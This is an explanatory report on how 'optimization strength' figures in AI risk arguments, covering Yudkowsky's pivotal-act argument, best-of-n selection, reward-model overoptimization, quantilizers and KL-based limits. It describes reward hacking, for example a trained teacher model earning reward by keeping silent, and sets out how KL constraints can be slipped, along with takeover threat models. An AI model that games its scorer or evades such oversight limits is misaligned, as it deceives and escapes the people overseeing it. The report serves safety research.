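# What "optimization strength" means in AI risk arguments: search power, breadth, distance from human data, autonomy and time horizon

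## The argument and the five quantities inside it

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), "optimization" means steering toward outcomes that rank high by some standard, as a chess program steers toward winning positions or a thermostat steers a room toward 20 degrees. Some systems optimize much more strongly than others. Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the claim that any AI that optimizes weakly enough to be safe is too weak to be transformative. This report calls that claim the tradeoff argument. A transformative AI could change the world's situation on a large scale, for example by greatly speeding up science or by ending a dangerous race to build AI.

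If the argument is sound, building modest systems has no lasting benefit, and someone will eventually have to make a dangerous system behave safely. If it is unsound, some systems may have the strengths that make them useful without those that make them dangerous. Much depends on what "optimizes" means. It can refer to how hard a system searches, how many domains it covers, how far it moves from human behaviour, how autonomously it acts or how far ahead it aims, and these do not necessarily increase together.

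### The argument in premises

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can reason across all the fields people can, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds the argument around the "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, defines this as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky's stock example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not recommend it, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need. With the rhetoric taken out, the argument goes like this:

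1. *The need.* Someone must use an AI to do one very large thing that stops everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world.
2. *The capability premise.* Doing that thing takes strong optimization, because the AI has to find plans that people could not find themselves.
3. *The safety premise.* An AI is passively safe, meaning safe without any working safeguards, only if it optimizes weakly.
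4. *The conclusion.* No AI is both passively safe and able to do the very large thing. There is no "pivotal weak act".

The conclusion covers only passive safety. Yudkowsky compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design keeps it from melting down. He thinks a strong and safe AI is possible in principle, but that nobody is on course to build one in time.

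Defenders find the argument strong partly because it covers both acts that people can carry out unaided and acts that they can't. If people could carry out the act unaided, they could do it today and would not need an AI. Since they can't, the AI must supply plans that nobody was close to finding, and a machine that finds such plans is no longer weak. One example of an act that is both weak and sufficient would refute the argument, but Yudkowsky says that people have looked and found none. His older wiki entry, *Safe but useless* (2016), considers one candidate. It describes a superintelligence in a box whose only output is a single bit, reporting whether a given theorem follows from the axioms of set theory. The box is probably safe, but nobody knows how to use such proofs to save the world. Arbital likewise lists proving the Riemann hypothesis and curing cancer among the feats that would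 not be pivotal.

*AGI Ruin* also rejects several ways to avoid its conclusion. It argues that building a narrow system would not work, because the methods that work best on the tasks people want carry over to tasks they don't want; nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones. It argues that a long period of safe practice would not be enough either, because nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, so the skill has to hold up far outside anything that training covered. Yudkowsky responds to the idea of checking an AI's plan before anyone carries it out by arguing that if people can foresee every effect of the plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain. Mathematics is the obvious test case, which he discussed with the researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. These replies concern different things: how many domains a system covers, how far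 it goes beyond its training, and how much it may do without approval. The charge that the argument relies on a single vague word is therefore not quite fair to the text, although the summary that people repeat does use only that word.

Some opponents accept the central point. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes the passage on weak acts and calls it correct. He disputes that one actor must perform a single act, since many states and companies might reach the same outcome piece by piece.

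### One word in two senses

A hypothetical case shows how the argument could go wrong. A hospital wants a drug for a rare disease and buys a program that simulates about a trillion molecules and prints the ten best on paper. The program has no network connection, and chemists decide which of the ten, if any, to make.

The hospital's safety officer and the head chemist mean different things by optimization strength. She says a design program is safe only if it optimizes weakly. She means autonomy, and she is right about a program that orders the ingredients, runs the synthesis and ships the pills without human approval. He says a design program will find the drug only if it optimizes strongly. He means search power, and he is also right, because there are a trillion molecules and a program that tried a thousand would find nothing. The program they own has little autonomy and a lot of search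 power. Unless autonomy and search power are the same quantity, or something links them so closely that a program with a lot of search power must also have a lot of autonomy, the two claims don't imply that no safe program can find the drug.

Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives defenders a good answer to this by locating the danger in plans rather than in "agents". If someone drew a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast-running emulations of human brains, Bensinger expects that pressing a button to execute it would very probably kill everyone, no matter who pressed the button. Plans are more likely to succeed if they gather resources and remove threats, and people are both. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), he adds that people who carry messages or do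 physical work for an AI need not understand what they are helping with. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be a molecule on the printed sheet that does harm in a way no chemist can detect.

If Bensinger is right, the safety premise is about search power and the equivocation disappears. The argument then depends on a factual claim that past a certain search power, and for goals of a certain difficulty, outputs become dangerous even when people carry them out by hand. Ten molecules and a plan for emulating brains may well differ in this respect, and Bensinger limits the claim to states of the world that are hard enough to reach. His thought experiment also draws plans at random from all the successful ones. A model that has learned from human writing would instead draw plans closer to those people would make. Bensinger replies that a model able to do such work would be more like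 an alien process that is good at imitation than like a human. That reply is about distance from human behaviour, which is a further quantity.

### Two thresholds or two regions

If optimization strength is a single scale, the tradeoff argument needs only two numbers: *s*, the greatest strength at which an AI is still safe, and *t*, the least strength at which it is transformative. The argument is that *s* < *t*. The metaphor in *Safe but useless* has this form, with sharpness as the scale: scissors sharp enough to cut paper can do some damage, and scissors wrapped in foam rubber can't cut paper. Bensinger also thinks in terms of a single scale when he discusses "mild optimization", the proposal to limit how hard an AI tries in general, and asks how anyone could impose such a limit without crippling the system.

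Each system can be treated as a point in a five-dimensional space, with one dimension for each quantity. The argument is then that the region of safe systems and the region of transformative systems do not overlap.

An example with invented numbers for two of the quantities, search and autonomy, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a system is safe if it searches no more than a million options or if it must stop every hour for a person's approval, and transformative if it searches at least a billion. If we consider only search, no system can be both, so the tradeoff argument seems to hold. But a system that searches a trillion options and stops every hour for approval is both safe and transformative. Now suppose that transformative work also requires ten hours without a stop, because people cannot keep up with it. Then no system can be both, this time because of autonomy. Data about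 search alone would not show this.

Using five quantities instead of one also limits what we can infer from an accident. If danger only ever rises with strength, then on a single scale, an accident with one system implies that every stronger system is at least as dangerous. With five quantities, it implies this only for systems that are at least as high on all five. If the five were independent, a system picked at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of being that high (one half multiplied by itself five times), and in 15 out of 16 pairs, neither system would outrank the other. In practice the quantities are related, since owners tend to give more freedom to systems that search well. The one-scale argument works better the more closely the five rise and fall together, and how closely they do so has to be measured.

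The burden of proof also shifts. A single system that is both safe and transformative would refute the claim that the safe and transformative regions never overlap, but no number of accidents could establish it. Establishing it requires a reason why transformative work itself forces some quantity past the point of safety. The transformative region may also have no sharp boundary. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* objects that the term "pivotal act" puts an artificial discontinuity into the space of actions.

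### Defining the quantities

Most of the AI systems at issue are language models, programs that take a stretch of text and assign probabilities to what comes next. A base model is a language model trained on a huge body of mostly human-written text, with no further training toward a goal. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score (the reward) and shifts toward whatever scored well. A reward model is a second model that predicts the scores people would give, so that a person doesn't have to score every attempt.

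*Search power* is how small a fraction of the possible answers or plans would score as well as the one the system finds. The measure goes back to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached, compare that with the number of all possible outcomes, and take a logarithm:

bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which counts as 2 bits because two in eight, or one in four, are at least that good. Each bit halves the set of options. Someone who views 1,024 randomly chosen flats and takes the best has done 10 bits of selection. The odds of matching 20 bits of selection by luck are about one in a million, and for 40 bits they are about one in a trillion.

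When some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, the measure uses the probability of getting a result this good by default instead of a count. The score depends heavily on the choice of default. A sensible English paragraph scores hundreds of bits if the default is random strings of letters, but almost none if the default is the ordinary output of a base model.

The measure has known faults. It uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the second best of three counts the same whether it is nearly perfect or nearly worthless. It also ignores effort. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization, though both take the same effort. A high score therefore doesn't show that the result took the system much effort, or that the system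 rather than its surroundings was responsible for it.

*Breadth* is the range of domains a system covers, and the simple way to measure it is to count them. The count can be of the domains the system knows about, the kinds of task it trained on, or the areas in which it has permission to act. A surgeon who has read all of medicine, but has trained and is licensed to operate only on hands, is broad in knowledge and narrow in training and permission. *Measuring Optimization Power* already distinguishes breadth from search power. It ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and in the comments Yudkowsky declines to equate intelligence with a number of bits in one arbitrary domain.

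*Distance from the human prior* is how much a system's outputs differ in probability from what it would have produced on the strength of human-made data alone. That starting distribution, the one a model learns before anyone optimizes it for a score, is the human prior; for a language model, the base model supplies it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P* gives the probabilities of the trained system's outputs and *Q* those of the base model, then

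KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = the sum over all outputs *x* of *P*(*x*) × log₂ (*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*))

The divergence is the average log-ratio of the trained system's probability to the base model's, over the outputs that the trained system gives. If a base model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after training it answers "yes" three times in four, the divergence is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. If it always answers "yes" after training, the divergence is exactly 1 bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Even a small shift of 0.19 bits at every word adds up to 190 bits over a thousand-word text.

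For example, a cook who has learned a family's recipes is at zero distance while he serves each dish as often as the family did. His distance grows as he serves dishes they would hardly ever have made, whether or not those dishes taste good. KL divergence therefore differs from search power, which requires ranking outcomes from better to worse. A broken model that repeats one nonsense word is very far from the human prior but has not found a good outcome. A base model that recites a famous proof has not moved from the prior at all, even though finding that proof by choosing symbols at random would be extremely improbable.

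*Autonomy* is how much a system can do in the world without a person approving each step. One can measure it by the number of actions or hours between approvals, provided one also considers what those actions can affect. An assistant who drafts letters for someone else to sign has little autonomy, while one who pays bills from the firm's account and reports at the end of the month has a lot, though the second may be no more intelligent than the first.

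*Time horizon* is how far ahead a system works or aims, in hours or years, but the term is used for at least four different lengths of time. Task length is how long the job would take a skilled person. Run length is how long the system keeps working without stopping. The training horizon is how long after an action its consequences still count toward the reward in training. The span of concern is how far into the future the system's goals extend. A gardener might spend an hour on a hedge (task length), work an eight-hour day (run length), get paid each Friday for how the flower beds look (training horizon), and plant an oak for people not yet born (span of concern).

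### Earlier attempts to split the notion

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) had already raised the suspicion that one word covers several things, in her case the word "goal-directed" in the wider argument for existential risk. One step of that argument is that economic pressure will favour goal-directed AI, and another is that goal-directed AI with slightly wrong goals would be a catastrophe. Grace doubts that the word means the same in both steps, because utility maximization (always doing whatever scores highest by one fixed standard) is what makes most goals deadly, and customers may want something much milder. She imagines a machine made of a vast number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house and never looks for a new way to do it.

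Grace places such systems on a spectrum, from a thermostat to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She wonders whether the spectrum has more than one dimension, because a system's tendency to modify itself to become more coherent may be separate from how consistently it judges options. Calling both "more agentic" would hide that difference.

Both of Grace's axes concern how steadily a system holds to a goal, which is a real property but not one of the five quantities. Two of the five do appear in her discussion. The reflex-driven house-tidier lacks search power, and on span of concern, she grants in a footnote that a maximizer that cares only about the near future need not want control of everything. Her remark on dimensions does not address breadth, autonomy or distance from the human prior.

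Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its environment, weighted by whether that environment is simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to many subgoals the agent must balance and order, and generality runs from one task to the full range of human cognitive work. They profile four systems: DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, OpenAI's early chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a browser, and Waymo's driverless car.

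| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In three of the six pairs among these four systems, each system grades higher than the other on at least one property. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less of everything else. Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than either language model but less generality. The paper's grades are judgments on a coarse scale, so they are weak as measurements, but a single ranking would still lose information.

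Autonomy as defined above covers both autonomy and efficacy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, and their generality is breadth of competence. Time horizon enters only as task length, through goal complexity. They suggest estimating goal complexity by the length of the plans an agent can carry out, compared with the time people need for similar tasks. The scheme leaves out run length, training horizon, span of concern, distance from the human prior and search power. The omission of search power is clear from AlphaGo, which beat the best human players but gets the lowest grade of the four systems on three of the four dimensions.

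Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also observe that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and surroundings its developers give it. A developer can therefore lower a system's autonomy quickly, without retraining it, by taking away its network access. Bensinger disputes that the danger falls along with the autonomy.

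## Choosing the best of many answers: search power and distance from the human prior

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, each sampled independently. A reward model then scores them all, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n is a useful first case because the choice of n almost exactly determines two of the five quantities, search power and distance from the human prior, which both rise with n. The other three don't change with n. The model's breadth of knowledge stays the same, it has almost no autonomy because the program only returns text, and the run length is a single answer.

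### Ten bits of selection, 8.6 bits of distance

Choosing the best of 1,024 answers is 10 bits of selection. The distance from the original model takes a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

It comes from ranking the answers. Give every answer the model might write a percentile *u* between 0 and 1, according to its score. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n falls at *u* with relative probability n × *u*ⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln *u*. For the best of n answers the average of ln *u* is −1/n, which gives the formula. (It assumes that answers never tie. If a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of a thousand copies achieves no selection and covers no distance.)

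With n = 1,024, ln n is 6.93, and subtracting 0.999 leaves 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits.

| Answers (n) | Selection (bits) | Distance (nats) | Distance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.84 | 2.6 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5.93 | 8.6 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

Selection and distance never differ by more than 1.44 bits. They differ because the best of 1,024 answers ranks in the top 1,024th of everything the model could write only about 63% of the time. A method that always drew at random from that top 1,024th would have a distance of exactly 10 bits.

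OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, which works through the mathematics of best-of-n, says that the KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done". Using KL divergence to measure search power does no harm for best-of-n, because the two numbers are close and the method changes only how often answers of each rank appear. In general, a large divergence doesn't show that a method has found good answers. Any method that reliably lands in the top 1,024th of a model's answers must end up at least 10 bits from that model, but a system can be hundreds of bits away without having found anything good, like the broken model that repeats one nonsense word.

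Sampling also gets expensive quickly, because each further bit doubles the number of answers.

### When the score stops tracking quality

All of this selection uses the reward model's score, a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how fast that happens.

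Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy scorers on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold scorer. The models were from the GPT-3 family and the exact numbers are out of date, but later work still builds on the shape of the curves.

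One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was a sponge, which is right, and its gold score was 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score had gone up from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score had dropped to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 beat the sponge. Single questions are this erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and *R* for the gain in gold score over the starting model, the fitted curves are:

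- best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β differ from one proxy to another. Roughly, α is how fast optimization improves results at first, and β is how quickly further optimization starts to make them worse. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1 and falls back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

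Suppose, with invented constants, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. True quality then peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at 25 nats, which takes roughly 200 billion answers. Anyone using best-of-n would run out of money long before generating that many. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, because each step changes the model a little and starts from where the last one ended.

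Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, so more optimization was possible before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The more capable model was no better at exploiting the scorer, but the experiment compared only two sizes.

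Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. For best-of-n the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without raising either score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

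This matters for any argument that measures how strongly a system optimizes by its distance from human data. Even if one of today's reasoning models has a large KL divergence from its base model, that alone would not show that it had searched harder than a best-of-n program.

Penalizing KL divergence during training did not help much either. In these experiments, a penalty worked like stopping early. Training ended at a smaller distance, but the gold score at that distance was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

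Two faults in a proxy could help explain the curves. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then only half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality. More selection would still always help, so this noise alone can't explain why the gold score turned down. Gao and colleagues think optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They did not expect models this weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

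### How much evidence the score rests on

Later work has found the same decline in quite different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in training methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with about half the error of a simple quadratic. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course on training with human feedback describes how practitioners see the training reward keep climbing while evaluations on real uses peak and then decline.

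Gao and colleagues had no clean law for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the scorer learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of answers, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With a KL budget of *K* nats, the gain in true reward is at most

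σ √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

For best-of-1,024, *K* is 5.93 nats, so the gain can't exceed 3.4 standard deviations. Doubling that limit requires four times the KL divergence, or about 55 billion answers. The number of comparisons also limits the gain, so beyond a certain KL divergence, generating more answers doesn't help. That point is about 13 nats with 300,000 comparisons that all bear on the question, and about 9 nats if only one answer in a hundred is relevant.

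They tested this with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of *M*. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies but worse for the larger ones, and growth in proportion to *M* or its square root fitted badly for all of them. The same law held for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the base model's answers to get the highest proxy score for a given KL divergence. This suggests that much of the extra distance in the 2022 runs was a by-product of the training process.

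The comparisons came from another model, not from people, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model against their proxies. Still, their result is a better guide than distance to where search goes wrong. The search helped as long as it stayed within what the scorer had evidence about, and the same number of nats can be too many for one scorer and fine for another. Aouad and colleagues contrast their work with a 2026 paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, which uses a similar model, but whose agent optimizes over a very large space of outcomes and with high probability does catastrophically badly.

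### Quantilizers

Safety researchers worry more about a rare disaster that happens to score well than about a falling average score. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer with a guarantee against this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, it imitates the person. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that always takes the best-scoring action the person might conceivably take.

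To derive the guarantee, let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, and let *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 be the harm it does.

1. The quantilizer gives probability *p*(*a*)/*q* to actions inside the top fraction and none to those outside it (an action right on the boundary gets something in between). So no action is ever more than 1/*q* times as likely as before.
2. Multiply by the harm: each action contributes at most *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q* to the expected harm.
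3. Add up all the actions. The total is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of the base distribution.

Suppose a person's ordinary actions have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and *q* is 1/1,024. Under the quantilizer, the chance of disaster is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. It only gets that high if every disastrous action scores in the top fraction. If harm is unrelated to the score, the risk stays at one in a million. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is or how to recognize one. Taylor also shows that no other strategy that guarantees this bound gets a higher expected score.

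Best-of-n has the same guarantee, with n in place of 1/*q*. A disastrous answer can be chosen only if it is among the n answers, so the best of 1,024 is at most 1,024 times as likely to be disastrous as a single answer.

The weak point is the base distribution. The bound is a multiple of that distribution's ordinary rate of disaster, which somebody has to know already, and it is worthless if that rate is one in a hundred. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds a subtler condition. It splits what people want into the written score and an unwritten remainder, and assumes that human demonstrations lose at most *k* on the remainder on average. A quantilizer then loses at most *k*/*q* on the remainder, provided that the remainder can only be a cost. If it can also be a benefit, a good average may hide disasters that large benefits offset, and a quantilizer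 could reproduce the disasters without the benefits. Carey proves that if the remainder has no limit in either direction, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

His experiments gave mixed results. He trained quantilizers on recordings of human play in three simulated tasks: a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game in which players can run up points by trapping the ball. The quantilizers beat a system that maximized the score outright in all three. One quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee strictly applied. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

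The guarantee also weakens with repetition. Two separate choices with *q* = 1/1,024 can make a particular pair of actions 1,024², or more than a million, times as likely. If the disaster depends on that combination, and the pair had a one-in-a-million chance to begin with, the bound allows the disaster to be certain. When each action does its harm separately, the expected harm of the whole series stays within 1,024 times what it would have been. A system that writes code word by word lacks this protection, since a harmful program may consist of words that are each ordinary. A low *q* is therefore much safer for a system that makes one choice than for one that makes many in a row.

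The tradeoff argument is easier to examine for quantilizers. Suppose a transformative plan has probability *g* under the base distribution. A quantilizer needs *q* to be about *g* to pick such plans reliably, which can raise the probability of a disaster from *b* to *b*/*g*. If *g* is one in a trillion, or 40 bits, then *b* must be below one in a quadrillion to keep the risk under 0.1%. The argument therefore depends on whether high-scoring disasters are rarer than transformative successes among the plans a person might produce. Bensinger's pessimism about randomly drawn plans does not settle this, because a quantilizer weights plans by how likely people are to think of them. A better base distribution, in which good plans are more common, would also reduce the amount of selection needed.

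### Heavy tails

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single output can become. Limits on KL divergence are much more common, but they cap only the average increase, measured on a log scale. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can stay within such a limit and still make some outputs far more likely.

It depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, as with wealth or stock market losses. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail, then for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. That policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score.

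An example shows why this takes so little KL divergence. Suppose the proxy's error exceeds any large number *t* with probability 1/*t*³, so that outputs with an error above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸. If the system instead produces them one time in 100,000, the average proxy score rises by at least 10 points (a million divided by 100,000). The KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10¹³), or 0.0003 nats. The system behaves as before the rest of the time, so average true quality barely changes unless the rare outputs are also extraordinarily good. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, even outputs with an error of 1,000 would be so rare that producing them one time in a hundred would take about 5,000 nats.

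Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the proxy score becomes very high while people get no more than the base model already gave them, not that there is a disaster in the ordinary sense. But a limit that lets some outputs become ten trillion times as likely is also a weak safeguard against actual disasters.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training would find them, and it does not apply if the reward is bounded. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences of words with abnormally high scores, but a model that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only a few hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. The paper's encouraging result for light tails, that true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty relaxes, assumes that the proxy's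 errors are independent of true quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is because the errors are not independent. Bounding the reward also has a drawback. If developers clip a trading program's reward to a fixed range, the program has no incentive to take account of gains or losses beyond that range.

Another remedy is to limit the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the example above, the ratio is 10¹³ for one output in 100,000, so the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, far above any sensible limit. More generally, the rise in average proxy score can't exceed the standard deviation of the score times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Limiting the divergence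 therefore closes the loophole whenever the standard deviation is finite, though some heavy-tailed distributions have an infinite one.

The choice of measure greatly affects how likely the one-in-a-million disaster can become. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,024 exactly reaches all three limits below, but other systems within the same limit can be far more dangerous.

| Limit on the system | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
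|---|---|
| No output more than 1,024 times as likely as before | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 1,023 | 3.2% |
| KL divergence of at most 10 bits | 55% |

So "10 bits from the human prior" can describe a system with a 0.1% risk of causing the disaster or one that is more likely than not to cause it. But changing the measure does not help if it compares the wrong things. Kwa and colleagues note that, according to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, comparing a system's individual actions with the base model's can miss what matters, and that it may be better to compare the situations the system ends up in.

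### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

The base distribution, used so far to represent human behaviour, is in practice a model's guess about it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this guess is worst exactly where safety depends on it. Suppose a bank clerk would never empty a customer's account. A model that has watched the clerk for a year can't be certain of that, so it gives the possibility a small probability. A system that stays close to the model may then empty an account, which makes its distance from the clerk infinite even though its distance from the model is tiny.

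Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives shorter explanations more weight. Suppose we add a clause to any explanation of the clerk's behaviour: "until the first day the bank opens under a new name, and from then on do whatever maximizes reward." If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the imitator gives the new explanation at least a millionth of the weight of the old one. Past data can't distinguish the two, because the bank has not changed its name yet. When it does, a reward-maximizing system can switch to the behaviour in the clause, which adds about 20 bits of KL once. It can then pursue reward indefinitely with almost no further increase in KL.

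More training data barely helps. As data accumulates, some simple events happen for the first time, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. To guard against this, the KL budget has to be tight, and it can hardly be relaxed as the imitator improves.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a copy of it to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and gave it a KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget early on to establish the silence. Silence was then the likely continuation,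 so maintaining it added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to that of the 20-nat system 89% of the time.

Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a distance of ten nats, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the trained system was further from people than from the model of people. When they made the conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, the budget per word fell, yet silence was at least as frequent. A limit that looks strict per word may therefore allow a complete change of behaviour.

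No one could build the ideal imitator in the theorem, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The silent teacher in the experiment is a bad outcome but hardly a dangerous one. The theorem also relies on reward-maximizing behaviour being simple to describe *because* it maximizes reward. The experiment doesn't test this step, since silence is simple to describe for other reasons.

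Cohen and colleagues would keep KL divergence and replace the imitator. They show that total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because it raises the probability only of the actions that maximize reward, even when the base distribution is perfectly trustworthy. KL divergence at least ensures that actions with zero probability under the base distribution stay at zero. Their pessimistic imitator uses all the reasonably plausible explanations of a person's behaviour and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and in the remaining cases the system stops and asks a person for help. With high probability, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also expect it to limit how far a system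 could surpass people, and they promise only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". This partly concedes the tradeoff argument, but that level of performance may be enough for a good deal of transformative work.

Quantilizers have the same problem. If the base distribution comes from a model, the one-in-a-million figure has to hold for that model in the current situation, and a spotless human record does not show that it does.

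### Seven bits or thirty-three

In 2022 alignment researchers argued online about whether anyone could search for a plan to cure cancer without finding one that does terrible harm. One participant asked why it should matter whether 1% of the candidate plans are good or only 0.00000001%. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection in the first case and 33 in the second. That did not look like a difference in kind to the participant, who would have been surprised if a method worked up to 50 bits and then abruptly failed.

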